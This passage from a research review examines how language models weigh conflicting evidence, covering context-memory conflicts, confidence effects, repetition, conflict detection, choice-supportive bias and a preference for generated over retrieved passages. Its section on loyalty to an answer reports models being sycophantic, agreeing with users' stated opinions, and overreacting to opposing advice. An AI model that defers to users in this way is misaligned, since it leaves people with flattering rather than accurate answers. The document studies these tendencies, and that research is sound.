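Xie and colleagues mixed questions on which the model's memory was right with questions on which it was wrong, so keeping the stored answer was sometimes correct. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, used only questions for which repeating the stored answer would be a mistake. They took six existing sets of questions, each paired with a real document containing the answer, and kept those that a model had answered wrongly from memory and whose document contradicted its answer. They report results for Llama2 and Mistral models and for GPT-3.5.

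The models seldom repeated their earlier wrong answer. Llama2-7B did so in 0.4% to 3.4% of cases, depending on the dataset, and Mixtral-8x7B in 0.1% to 6.2%. Both gave the correct answer about 77% of the time on average. Most of the remaining answers were new errors, so the models misread the document far more often than they ignored it.

In the few cases where a model kept its wrong answer, that answer often appeared in the document. For example, one question asks who was the main performer at that year's Super Bowl halftime show. The document says that Coldplay headlined, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests, and the model's answer from memory was Beyoncé. For Llama2-7B, the wrong answer appeared in the document in 32% to 88% of the cases where the model kept it, but in only 5% to 28% of all the conflicts. When the wrong answer was in the text, Llama2-7B was 4 to 11 percentage points more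 likely to keep it, and Mixtral-8x7B was 2 to 10 points more likely. Kortukov and colleagues call this tendency a parametric bias, describe it as a type of confirmation bias, and suggest that it could explain the two-sided results of Xie and colleagues. The bias also fits the effect of the bare name well.

Ordinary reading errors could also explain this correlation. Because the prompt told the models to extract their answer from the document, a model that misreads the text will usually pick another name in it, and it can pick Beyoncé only if the document mentions her. Documents with several plausible performers are also harder to read correctly. The researchers therefore ran two experiments in which they changed the text.

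They first masked the model's wrong answer by replacing its beginning with a blank. Models then kept the answer less often. On the Natural Questions set, Llama2-7B's rate fell from 1.4% to 0.7%. But the share of correct answers hardly rose on any dataset and fell slightly on most, because the models mostly made some other mistake instead. In these documents, the stored belief seems to have influenced which wrong answer the model gave more than whether it answered wrongly.

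The other experiment did the reverse, adding the model's own wrong answer after the document on a line that began "Unrelated text:". In one example, the question asks which station besides BBC Radio 5 will broadcast a game, and the added text is just the name of a different station, talkSPORT. On the SQuAD dataset, the added line raised the rate at which Llama2-7B kept its wrong answer from 0.4% to 12.0%, and its correct answers fell from 90.3% to 77.3%. Mixtral-8x7B was more resistant on SQuAD, where its rate of keeping the wrong answer rose from 0.1% to 2.8%, but on TriviaQA that rate rose by almost ten percentage points.

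This is stronger evidence that agreement with memory can do harm, because the added line gave the model no reason to change its reading of the document. But memory may not explain the whole effect. A plausible station name just before the question could mislead a model even if the name didn't match its memory. Measuring how much the match contributed would require a comparison with such a name.

### How confidence changes the outcome

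If models weigh evidence at all sensibly, they should give up a weakly held answer more easily than a firmly held one. Wu, Wu and Zou tested this in *ClashEval* (2024) with 1,294 questions on drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. Each question came with one document, in which they changed the answer by varying amounts. For example, they multiplied a number by between 0.1 and 10, or changed the name Bob Green to Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

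The measure of confidence, available for only some of the models, was the average probability that a model gave to the words of its own answer when it had no document. The higher this probability, the less often the model adopted the document's answer. The strength of the relationship varied by subject. At its steepest, the adoption rate fell by 4.5 percentage points for every 10-point rise in probability, so a model would be about 22 points less likely to give up an answer it had rated at 90% than one it had rated at 40%. The models also adopted an altered value less often the further it was from their own. A reasoner following Bayes' rule would show both patterns, and an experimenter who recorded only how often a model kept its answer could mistake either for confirmation bias.

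Wu and colleagues found mostly the opposite error, in which models gave up a correct answer for a false one in a document. When the document was right and the model's memory was wrong, the six models kept the wrong answer in only 4% to 7% of cases. When the memory was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the false answer 60.8% of the time and kept its own 32.7% of the time. Claude Opus did best, adopting the false answer 31.3% of the time. These tests presented evidence for only one side, so they don't contradict the results with passages on both sides, but they make it unlikely that models are generally reluctant to give up their beliefs.

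Wu and colleagues also tried overriding the models' choice of answer. They compared GPT-4o's confidence in its answers with and without the document, adjusted for the tendency of a document to raise nearly all confidence scores, and took whichever answer ranked higher. Accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, so GPT-4o had not been making full use of its own confidence. The gain would be smaller in ordinary use. As the researchers acknowledge, the dataset has up to ten altered versions of each document, so distrusting a document is correct more often than it normally would be.

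### Larger groups of documents

All of this work used models from 2024 or earlier, and most of it gave them one or two documents at a time. A search usually returns more, and some of the results repeat each other. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) studies that situation with GroupQA, a dataset of 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 web documents that another model labelled as supporting "yes" or "no". Each question has about nine documents on average, split almost evenly between the two sides.

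Naphade recorded each model's answer without documents, then checked whether it changed when the model was given them. In a separate test on 200 questions, the model received up to ten documents that all opposed its first answer. These were either separate documents or reworded copies of one document. The table shows the share of questions on which the answer changed.

| Model | All documents, both sides | Separate opposing documents | Rewordings of one opposing document |
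|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 17.1% | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 21.5% | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.4% | 67.3% | 73.7% |

The low figures for mixed documents are little evidence of bias, because an ideal observer would also seldom change its answer when the evidence is so evenly divided. More notably, models kept about a third of their answers when every document opposed them. This could be confirmation bias, but the evidence was often poor. The labelling model rated three quarters of the documents as weak, and one of the "no" documents on whether diamond mining helps local economies is only a reference to a journal article. When models did change their answers, they did so after fewer than two separate documents on average.

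Models are more clearly wrong to be swayed by repetition, because a reworded copy adds no evidence. In all four models, ten reworded versions of one document changed more answers than ten separate documents did. Naphade compares this to the illusory truth effect, the human tendency to rate a statement as truer after hearing it repeatedly. For Llama-3.1-70B, separate documents changed more answers when there were only one or two, but the copies overtook them as the number grew. The rewording itself may have helped, because a language model had turned raw web text into clean prose, while the separate documents still contained menus, fragments and references.

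Repetition can look like confirmation bias, but it is a different effect because it can strengthen either side. In the two-sided experiments, the supporting passage repeated what the model already had in memory. If models treat repetition as agreement between sources, that passage would have had too much influence. In GroupQA, repetition had less effect when the context began with one document on each side. Llama-3.1-70B then gave relatively more weight to separate documents, but in some tests the smaller models still responded more to copies.

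Naphade also tested the order of one supporting and one opposing document. Models were more likely to keep their first answer when the supporting document came first, and for Llama-3.1-70B the difference was 3.5%. Naphade attributes this to anchoring, in which the model judges later text against what came first. That would fit earlier research Naphade cites, which found that models pay disproportionate attention to the opening of a text, but GroupQA doesn't test the mechanism.

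A model can produce this result without any prior belief if it favours whatever it reads first. It will then keep its answer more often when the supporting document comes first than when the opposing one does. Some models favour the last passage instead, as PaLM2 and Llama2-7B did in 2023. Measuring confirmation bias therefore requires testing both orders and averaging the results, or an effect of document position may be mistaken for a preference about content.

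### Do models notice the conflict?

A model can only weigh two passages against each other if it detects that they disagree. The newest studies seem to contradict one another on whether models can do this. Naphade reports that the models detected the conflict more than 89.8% of the time, but Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, found that even GPT-5.2 consistently failed to detect conflicts.

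The two studies set very different tasks. Naphade prompted the model to say whether each document supported "yes" or "no". The documents were included because they were relevant to the question, and the prompt suggested that they might disagree. Models assigned individual documents to the right side at least 76.2% of the time. Since every question in GroupQA has documents on both sides, the detection rate doesn't measure how often a model would report a conflict that wasn't there.

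Östling and Kurfalı hid the conflict in a collection of news articles. One article mentions in passing that John Delcroft, the original lead vocalist of Cinderfax, praised an album cover. Another names John Ashwren as the original lead vocalist. The band and the surnames are invented, so the model has no stored answer. The researchers then asked who the vocalist was and told the model to answer with only the full name. They counted a conflict as noticed if the reply contained both names.

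A model that noticed the conflict and obeyed the instruction would therefore score as having missed it. Much of the apparent failure to notice conflicts was compliance with the requested format, as the researchers found when they repeated part of the test without the instruction. In collections of about 1,000 words, GPT-5.2 gave both names in 2 of 3,000 replies with the instruction and in 1,113 (37%) without it. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, went from 1 to 367.

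GPT-5.2 still gave one name without mentioning the other in 63% of its replies. Text length also matters. With collections of about 25,000 words and no restriction on the answer, GPT-5-nano gave both names in only 12 of 3,000 replies. Östling and Kurfalı also ran the reasoning models at their lowest setting. They contrast their results with a study by Lovering and colleagues, in which the best models reasoned at length, were told to look for contradictions, and found about 60% of those the researchers had inserted.

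Current models can often find a contradiction when asked to look for one, but often don't mention it when asked something else. Giving them the option to express doubt isn't always enough to change this. Xie and colleagues offered "uncertain" as an option in every test. With one passage on each side, ChatGPT chose "uncertain" for only 0.6% of PopQA questions, but for 33.7% of StrategyQA questions, which take several steps of reasoning to answer. The open models hardly ever chose it on either dataset.

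Detecting a conflict also doesn't mean a model can identify how it affected the answer. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document's removal would change its decision most, then removed the documents one at a time to check. The model picked the right document on 26% of questions, compared with about 11% for guessing among nine documents, so it had some ability to identify what influenced its decisions, but not much.

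The invented names also show what models do when they have no prior belief. Östling and Kurfalı put the two conflicting sentences in different languages and then swapped the languages. Most of the 12 models were less likely to choose a name if its sentence was in Russian, and several preferred the sentence in the language of the question. Language decided the choice in fewer than one case in ten. Their earlier work suggests that the form of the name often matters, with models preferring some made-up words to others. In a test with real names, a similar preference could be mistaken for confirmation bias, because a model that favors a name is more likely both to give it as an answer from memory and to choose the passage that contains it. Separating the two effects would require testing the same pair of passages on models that already believe an answer and on models that have none.

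## Does a model hold to an answer because it can see having given it?

Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT its own account of Martin Ransohoff's career without labelling it as ChatGPT's. But in a conversation, a model's first answer stays in the context, labelled as its own, while the user objects or pastes in a new document. A model has choice-supportive bias if seeing that it gave an answer makes it more confident in that answer and less willing to change it. Confirmation bias concerns how the model weighs other evidence, so a model could have either bias without the other.

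Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment that measures the two effects separately. The figures below come from their July 2025 preprint, *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version in 2026.

### Showing and hiding the first answer

Most of the results are for Gemma 3 12B, an openly available Google model with 12 billion parameters. Each trial had four steps:

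1. The model answered a question with two options, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. The researchers calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave to "a" and "b".
2. A new prompt repeated the question. It showed either the model's first answer or "xx" in its place.
3. The same prompt described another model, the adviser, with a stated accuracy between 50% (no better than guessing) and 100%. The adviser had chosen the same option, chosen the other one, or had its answer replaced by "xx". No such adviser existed.
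4. The model gave a final answer. The researchers again recorded its confidence in the option it had chosen first, even if it now preferred the other.

Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 combinations of display, advice and stated accuracy. The researchers had adjusted the model's confidence scores to match its actual accuracy as closely as possible, using 40,000 separate questions.

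Nobody could run this experiment on people, because they remember what they have just answered. A language model has no memory of earlier prompts beyond the text it is given, so writing "xx" in place of the first answer removes it completely. The question, the advice and the model's weights are the same in both versions, so any systematic difference in the results comes from the visible answer.

When its first answer is hidden, the model answers the question afresh, so a "change of mind" means only that its two answers differ. Some of these differences are due to chance, because the researchers sampled the model's answers at random according to their probabilities. The trials with a hidden answer and no advice measure how often answers differ by chance.

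### What the visible answer changed

Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was shown, averaged over all types of advice. When the adviser disagreed, it changed its answer in 85.0% of cases with the first answer hidden and 39.2% with it shown. It never changed its answer when it could see it and the adviser agreed or gave no opinion. The averages imply that it changed its answer in roughly 12% of cases when the first answer was hidden and the adviser gave no opinion.

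Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, after allowing for the advice. An ideal observer's confidence would stay the same, because its own answer adds no information about the city. When Gemma received no advice, its confidence was on average almost exactly what it should have been with the answer hidden, but 21 percentage points too high with the answer shown.

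This is much clearer evidence of a bias than the memorization ratios, because Kumaran and colleagues first measured the model's confidence and then added something that should not have changed it.

### Opposing advice counts for too much

They also compared Gemma's response to advice with that of an ideal observer. Suppose a model is 80% confident in option b, or odds of 4 to 1, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks option a. The adviser would say "a" 30% of the time if b were correct and 70% of the time if a were correct, so the likelihood ratio for b is 3/7. The new odds are 4 × 3/7, or 12 to 7, a probability of about 63%. The ideal observer becomes less confident but keeps its answer. If the adviser picks b instead, the odds rise to 28 to 3, or about 90%.

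When the answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as it should have after opposing advice. After agreeing advice, it rose only 1.095 times as far as it should have. In the worked example, a factor of 2.58 would turn the 17-point fall into a 43-point fall. The model's confidence would end at about 37%, and it would switch answers.

Gemma's choices show the same overreaction. An ideal observer switches only if its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. The table compares this threshold with the confidence below which Gemma switched more than half the time, again with its answer hidden.

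| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal observer switches below | Gemma usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser who is right half the time on a two-option question provides no information, yet advice from one usually led Gemma to reverse an answer it held with 70% confidence. The prompt reminded Gemma that it could change its answer, but Gemma seldom did so when it got the same reminder without advice.

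Kumaran and colleagues found that the factor for opposing advice was larger than the factor for agreeing advice. The opposite would be true if models gave too much weight to evidence that agrees with them, so they conclude that models show no confirmation bias under these conditions. This fits the finding by Wu and colleagues that models often gave up correct answers for false ones in a document.

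The asymmetry arises partly because confidence that starts at 80% can rise by only 20 points but can fall by 80, which leaves less room for an exaggerated response to agreeing advice. This probably doesn't explain all of it. In the worked example, if a model exaggerated both kinds of advice equally in terms of odds and had a factor of 2.58 for opposing advice, its factor for agreeing advice would be about 1.6.

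The ceiling on confidence matters more when the answer is visible, because Gemma's confidence was then already above 90% in most of the trials with agreeing advice. As the researchers acknowledge, the experiment therefore can't show whether a model that sees its own answer gives agreeing evidence too much weight. The advice was also just a letter and an accuracy figure. A passage has to be interpreted, which leaves more room for a belief to affect how the model understands it.

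When Gemma could see its answer and the adviser disagreed with it, Gemma still overreacted to the advice, by a factor of 2.0 after the researchers subtracted the confidence boost from seeing the answer. That boost offset the overreaction, and Gemma ended about 9 points too confident, compared with 30 points too unsure when the answer was hidden. A test that always showed the answer would have made Gemma look fairly well calibrated under criticism.

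### Copying, context or authorship

A model might keep its visible answer by copying it without reconsidering the question. Kumaran and colleagues tested this with a very easy task, picking the even number from a pair of two-digit numbers, and sometimes presented the wrong answer as the model's own. The model changed this planted answer in 74.5% of cases and its real answer in 8.8%, so it was not copying blindly. It still kept an obviously wrong answer about a quarter of the time, though these averages cover every type of advice. The result is also weaker evidence about hard questions, where a model is less certain of the right answer and may rely more on the visible one.

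Another possible explanation is that models rely more on the context, which contains the visible answer, than on their weights, which store the latitudes. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities with four-letter names and put all their latitudes in the prompt, so that the facts were in the context too. The model changed its answer in 33.2% of cases when the answer was hidden and 17.2% when it was shown. This 16-point gap is close to the 19-point gap in the main experiment. The preprint is inconsistent about whether the bias was reliably smaller here, but most of it clearly remained.

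In the last control, the effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model of similar size and unknown accuracy. The model departed from that answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, a difference that could be due to chance. This makes it unlikely that the bias is simply anchoring to whatever answer came first.

If anything, the labels should have had the opposite effect. Another model's answer is new evidence if that model does better than guessing, whereas the model's own answer is not. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the bias to a drive for self-consistency, similar to one that psychologists have proposed for people. The control shows that the label matters, but not why. The prompt's statement that the other model's accuracy was unknown may have contributed, because it gave the model a reason for doubt that was absent from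 the main experiment.

The control is also relevant to Xie and colleagues' results, because their passages had no stated author. If the bias depends on telling the model that an answer is its own, it probably doesn't explain why their models returned to their stored answers when those passages were present.

### GPT-4o, o1-preview and a larger Gemma

Kumaran and colleagues repeated the main experiment on other models with fewer questions. GPT-4o got 93% of the original questions right, so they gave it and o1-preview a harder set with closer answer options. The table shows how much less often each model changed its answer when it could see that answer, how often it changed its answer when given opposing advice, and how far its confidence moved compared with an ideal observer's.

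| Model | Fewer changes with answer shown | Changed under opposing advice, hidden | Changed under opposing advice, shown | Response to opposing advice | Response to agreeing advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 points | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 times ideal | 1.095 times ideal |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 points | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 times ideal | 1.26 times ideal |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 points | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 times ideal | 1.08 times ideal |
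| o1-preview | 24.5 points | 81.8% | 36.2% | Not measured | Not measured |

All four models changed their answers less often when they could see them, but the practical effect varied. Without advice, GPT-4o changed a visible answer only 0.7% of the time, compared with 35.2% when the answer was hidden. But it changed its answer after opposing advice nearly as often when the answer was visible as when it was hidden.

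The comparison with an ideal observer is also less reliable for GPT-4o than for Gemma 3 12B. When GPT-4o couldn't see its earlier answer and received no advice, its confidence was already about 15 points lower than it should have been, so something about the second prompt lowered its confidence. This general drop makes the response to opposing advice look larger and the response to agreeing advice look smaller. Gemma 3 12B had no such drop.

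OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, had the largest gap in the table. The researchers measured only its choices, on 150 questions per condition, because OpenAI did not give outsiders access to its probabilities. But o1-preview also had a better reason to rely on its first answer. The prompt showed the letter it had chosen without the reasoning behind it, so trusting that earlier work may have been sensible even though the model could no longer read it. This doesn't apply to Gemma and GPT-4o, which answered directly.

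A fifth model, from DeepSeek and with 7 billion parameters, couldn't use the advice. It changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed (47.2%) than when the adviser disagreed (33.7%), and the researchers didn't analyse it further.

The pattern in Gemma 3 12B extends beyond latitudes. Kumaran and colleagues built a statistical model that predicted Gemma's final confidence from its initial confidence, the advice and whether its first answer was visible. They fitted the model to four-option factual questions, and it then closely predicted Gemma's behaviour on school maths problems.

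### When the belief comes before the reasoning

Hiding a model's earlier answer from it doesn't remove the belief behind that answer, and the belief may shape the model's reasoning even before it first answers. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for this effect in chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. They tested three open models, Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and OLMo2-7B, on multiple-choice questions about common sense, social situations, everyday physics, general knowledge and algebra.

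They treated the probabilities a model gave the options without any reasoning as its belief, and judged the belief stronger when the probabilities were more concentrated on one option. They then examined separately how the model reasoned from the question and how it answered from the question and the reasoning together.

Wan, Jia and Li analyse Mistral-7B most closely, using common-sense questions. When the model's prior belief was strong, its reasoning was shorter, included fewer grounds for rejecting the other options and more often supported the answer it already favoured. Confident wrong answers usually stayed wrong. Reasoning lowered Mistral's accuracy on these questions from 71.1% to 69.0% but raised it from 21.7% to 34.3% on algebra, where the researchers think prior belief interferes less. The other two models improved on both tasks, which the researchers attribute to those models'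 weaker beliefs.

These correlations are weak evidence of bias. The same weights produce the belief and the reasoning, so if they encode the answer, the reasoning will tend to reach it. An ideal observer with strong evidence would also seldom change its answer. Algebra may benefit more from written reasoning because it requires intermediate calculations.

To separate the reasoning from the belief, the researchers also gave one model reasoning written by another. They used only cases where the reasoning contained enough information to settle the question and pointed to a different answer from the one the receiving model favoured. The table shows how often the receiving model followed the reasoning.

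| Questions | Reasoning written by | Model answering | Strong belief | Medium belief | Weak belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | 50.0% | 63.6% | 77.6% |
| Common sense | OLMo2-7B | Mistral-7B | 51.0% | 71.8% | 83.3% |
| Social situations | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | 41.7% | 42.5% | 56.5% |
| Social situations | OLMo2-7B | Mistral-7B | 38.0% | 56.7% | 69.8% |

The models couldn't see any earlier answer of their own, so this resistance isn't choice-supportive bias. It is closer to confirmation bias, but Bayes' rule also predicts that models with stronger beliefs will resist more. The scores measure how often a model followed the reasoning, right or wrong, and there is no ideal observer to show how often it should have. Resistance is harder to justify in models with weak beliefs, which rejected between 17% and 44% of the arguments despite having little reason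 to prefer their own answer.

A similar effect may occur within a single piece of reasoning. Wan, Jia and Li observed that when a model stated a conclusion partway through, for example that one option was the most appropriate, the statement strongly influenced the later steps and the final answer. They studied only one round of reasoning in small models and didn't include reasoning models such as o1, which can reconsider a conclusion before they answer.

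### How models describe the option they chose

People tend to credit the option they chose with good features and the one they rejected with bad ones. Psychologists call this choice-supportive bias and mostly study it in how people remember and judge their options. Zhuang, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted two tests of this kind for language models in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*.

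The first was a memory test on 17 models from the GPT, Claude, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each model chose one option from each of five pairs. Every option had ten features, such as comfortable seats or an unidentified rattle, and the model then had to say which option each feature belonged to. Most models were more accurate about good features when the features belonged to an option they had chosen. The GPT models were also more accurate about the bad features of chosen options, so they may have tended to assign any feature to the option they had picked. Larger models in a family were generally less biased, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no significant bias. The full list of features was still in the context, so these were reading errors rather than memory failures.

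The other test, on 19 models, didn't depend on recall. A model chose between two job candidates, each with three good, three bad and three neutral traits assigned at random. A second instance was told which candidate had been chosen and explained what the neutral traits meant. GPT-4o scored each explanation from −5 (unfavourable) to 5 (favourable). Most models described the chosen candidate's neutral traits favourably or neutrally, and all of them described the rejected candidate's unfavourably. The 284 people who took the same test averaged 2.11 for the chosen candidate and −2.17 for the rejected one, a wider gap than many models had.

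The choice may not have caused this gap, because the model might have described the two candidates just as differently before choosing. It picks the candidate whose good and bad traits it rates more favorably, and those traits may also affect how it interprets the neutral ones.

Zhuang and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the choice by adding two words to the prompt. With the wording "was chosen", the average scores were 2.30 for the chosen candidate and −1.6 for the rejected one. With "was chosen by you", they were 3.50 and −2.3, so the gap grew from 3.9 to 5.8. This agrees with the control in which Kumaran and colleagues attributed the answer to another model, since both studies found a stronger effect when the choice was presented as the model's own. But the size of the increase is uncertain, because the reported standard error of the 2.30 score is 2.09, which is larger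 than that score's 1.2-point rise.

A follow-up paper, *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), reports memory test results for some newer models. The advantage for good features of chosen options was 32 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini, 12 for GPT-4o, 7 for Qwen3-235B and 6 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Further training on balanced examples removed most of it. These results suggest that stronger models misattribute features less, though they aren't necessarily less attached to their answers. GPT-4o had a fairly small bias on this test but almost never changed a visible answer in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment when there was no advice.

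### Loyalty to an answer and agreement with a user

Models also tend to agree with their users' opinions, which researchers call sycophancy. Sycophancy is easy to confuse with choice-supportive bias because both can make a model stick to a false claim. Kim and Torr define confirmation bias as amplifying the user's framing, but some of the studies they cite in support show models reinforcing their own early commitments or favouring answers similar to their own.

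Sycophancy can conflict with a model's tendency to keep its first answer. Suppose a model has said that Ransohoff produced *The Cardinal*, and the user replies that it was Preminger. Sycophancy favours switching to Preminger, while the other tendency favours staying with Ransohoff. If the user had said Ransohoff too, both would favour the same answer, and the model's reply wouldn't show which had influenced it. A test therefore has to make the user disagree with the model and hide the model's first answer from it in some trials.

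Kumaran and colleagues hid the answer, but their adviser was another model and the user expressed no view, so their figures don't directly measure agreement with users. They suggest that training on human preferences may have made models too deferential to anyone who disagrees, which could explain the overreaction to opposing advice. They also argue that sycophancy alone can't explain their results, because a sycophantic model would also overreact to advice that agrees with it. That argument isn't decisive, since a deferential model has little to concede when it already agrees with its adviser. The trials without advice are stronger evidence, because they contained no opinion to defer to and Gemma was still 21 points too confident when it could see its own answer.

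## Do models prefer passages that look complete?

Search systems usually split long documents into short passages, often after a fixed number of words, so a retrieved passage can stop in the middle of a sentence or an argument. A passage that a language model writes on request is normally complete. If models give complete passages extra weight, they will tend to favor generated passages over retrieved ones, even when the retrieved evidence is correct and the model has no stored answer that contradicts it.

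Tan and colleagues tested this in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*. They were interested in systems that supplement retrieved passages with a background passage that a model writes from memory. They had noticed that models given both kinds of passage sometimes failed on questions they had answered correctly from the retrieved passage alone.

### A generated passage against a retrieved one

The researchers took about 32,500 questions from two standard sets, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and put each question through four steps:

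1. A search model fetched the Wikipedia passage that best matched the question, and a language model wrote a background passage for the same question.
2. The model under test answered the question twice, once from each passage alone. The researchers kept the question only if each answer appeared word for word in its passage.
3. They kept the question only if exactly one of the two answers was correct.
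4. The model answered again with both passages in its context. The researchers compared this answer with the two earlier ones to see which passage it had followed.

Without a limit, the generated passages ran to more than 250 words, so the researchers asked for a set length. The generated passages then averaged 103 to 110 words, against about 107 for the retrieved ones. The researchers also randomised the order of the two passages, because models often favour one position. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, found a consistent bias towards earlier evidence across seven models.

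In the main test, each model read passages it had written. The table shows how often it answered correctly when both passages were present.

| Model | Natural Questions, only retrieved passage right | TriviaQA, only retrieved passage right | Natural Questions, only generated passage right | TriviaQA, only generated passage right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 17.7% | 19.1% | 91.3% | 94.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 14.9% | 18.5% | 91.9% | 94.1% |
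| Llama2-13b | 18.6% | 20.3% | 90.2% | 92.1% |
| Llama2-7b | 21.5% | 22.2% | 70.8% | 81.2% |

Because of the third step, every model had answered all of these questions correctly from the right passage alone, so accuracy started at 100%. Adding an incorrect generated passage lowered it to between 14.9% and 22.2%. Adding an incorrect retrieved passage lowered it much less.

Search quality doesn't explain the difference. When Tan and colleagues replaced the search model's choice with a passage people had picked as the right one, Llama2-7b's preference for generated text weakened only slightly. Passage order doesn't explain it either, since GPT-3.5 strongly favoured the generated passage whichever came first.

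### How much of the preference is a mistake?

To summarise which passage a model follows, the researchers defined a score called DiffGR:

DiffGR = (ρ_gen − ρ_ret) / (ρ_gen + ρ_ret)

Here ρ_gen is the share of final answers that match the generated passage's answer, and ρ_ret is the share that match the retrieved passage's answer. DiffGR is 1 if the model always follows the generated passage, −1 if it always follows the retrieved one, and 0 if it follows both equally often. Like the memorization ratio, it leaves out answers that match neither passage. Of the remaining answers, the share that match the generated passage is (1 + DiffGR) / 2.

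For example, when only the retrieved passage was right on Natural Questions, 70.8% of GPT-3.5's answers followed the generated passage, 14.7% followed the retrieved one and 14.5% matched neither. DiffGR is therefore (70.8 − 14.7) / (70.8 + 14.7), or 0.66. Of the answers that matched one of the two passages, 83% followed the generated one.

Tan and colleagues take −1 as the ideal score on these questions and 1 as the ideal when only the generated passage is right. A model could reach both only if it knew in advance which passage was correct. A fairer standard is what a well-informed reader could achieve, and such a reader might have good reason to trust the generated text. On Natural Questions, GPT-4's own passage was right in 1,120 of 1,883 conflicts, so always following it would have given 59.5% accuracy, better than always following Wikipedia. GPT-4's actual choices gave about 61.5%. On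 TriviaQA, its own passages were right in 72% of conflicts.

This defence doesn't work for Llama2-7b, because its own passages weren't accurate enough to justify such a strong preference for them. In its conflicts on Natural Questions, the generated passage was right in 1,423 cases and the retrieved one in 1,381. Yet when the generated passage was wrong, the model followed it about three times as often as it followed the retrieved one.

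### Agreement with stored beliefs

One possible cause is confirmation bias of the kind Xie and colleagues reported, since a passage that a model writes from memory will probably contain the answer the model would give without it. Tan and colleagues therefore asked each model the questions without any passage and kept only those where its answer differed from the answers in both passages.

The preference hardly changed. On Natural Questions, when only the retrieved passage was right, GPT-3.5's DiffGR was 0.68 on the 457 remaining questions, up from 0.66, and Llama2-13b's was 0.58, down from 0.60. Both models gave their stored answer in only about 1% of cases, so agreement with that answer is not the main cause of the preference.

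A model that gives one answer when asked directly but writes a different one into a passage may consider both fairly likely, so it could still partly agree with the passage. The test would miss this because it records only the model's first choice. Results with passages written by other models weaken this objection. GPT-3.5 had a DiffGR of 0.63 when it read passages by Llama2-13b, nearly as high as with its own. Llama2-13b's score fell to 0.40 with passages by GPT-3.5, but this still means that 70% of its traceable answers followed the generated text. Different models can share the same misconceptions, so these results don't fully rule out the objection.

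### Whole and truncated passages

The researchers next tested whether the generated passages had an advantage because they were complete. They compared three versions, all about 105 words long:

- A whole passage, which the model wrote to the requested length.
- A passage cut at the end of a sentence. The model wrote without a length limit, and the researchers kept only the beginning. This version has complete sentences but lacks semantic completeness.
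- A passage cut from the same longer text at a fixed length, usually in the middle of a sentence. This version lacks both kinds of completeness, like most retrieved passages.

Each version appeared alongside the same kind of retrieved passage as before, on questions where only the retrieved passage was right. The table gives DiffGR, then the share of traceable answers that followed the generated passage.

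| Questions | Model | Whole passage | Cut at a sentence end | Cut mid-sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (88%) | 0.49 (74%) | 0.48 (74%) |
| Natural Questions | Llama2-13b | 0.61 (80%) | 0.26 (63%) | 0.22 (61%) |
| TriviaQA | GPT-3.5 | 0.64 (82%) | 0.58 (79%) | 0.57 (78%) |
| TriviaQA | Llama2-13b | 0.62 (81%) | 0.28 (64%) | 0.28 (64%) |

In three of the four comparisons, models followed the generated passage much less often when it was only the beginning of a longer text. Whether the last sentence was finished made almost no difference, so the models were probably not reacting to a broken sentence, the most visible sign of a cut.

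The effect for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA was small, and there is little evidence for it. Only 181 questions remained in that test, so the fall from 82% to 79% is a difference of about five answers. Models still preferred truncated passages to retrieved ones in every comparison, so completeness can explain only part of the preference for generated text.

Tan and colleagues matched the versions for similarity to the question as well as length, keeping only questions where the versions' similarity scores differed by less than 0.05. For GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions, whole passages and those cut at a sentence end had the same average score (0.873), so similarity can't account for the fall from 88% to 74%. The match was less exact for Llama2-13b, whose whole passages on TriviaQA scored 0.891, compared with 0.883 for the cut ones and 0.863 for the retrieved passages. Some of that model's larger effect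 may come from similarity, although the researchers report the same conclusions with a stricter limit of 0.005.

A bigger problem is that the whole and truncated passages were different texts. A model that has to finish in 105 words writes a short article with an introduction and a conclusion, while the first 105 words of a long article are mostly introduction. In one of the researchers' examples, the question is what the Allies called the German First World War defence line that Germans knew as the Siegfried Line. The correct answer is the Hindenburg Line, but the model wrote "Westwall". Both passages open with that wrong answer, but the whole one repeats it in the last sentence, while the truncated one ends with a list of bunkers and tank traps.

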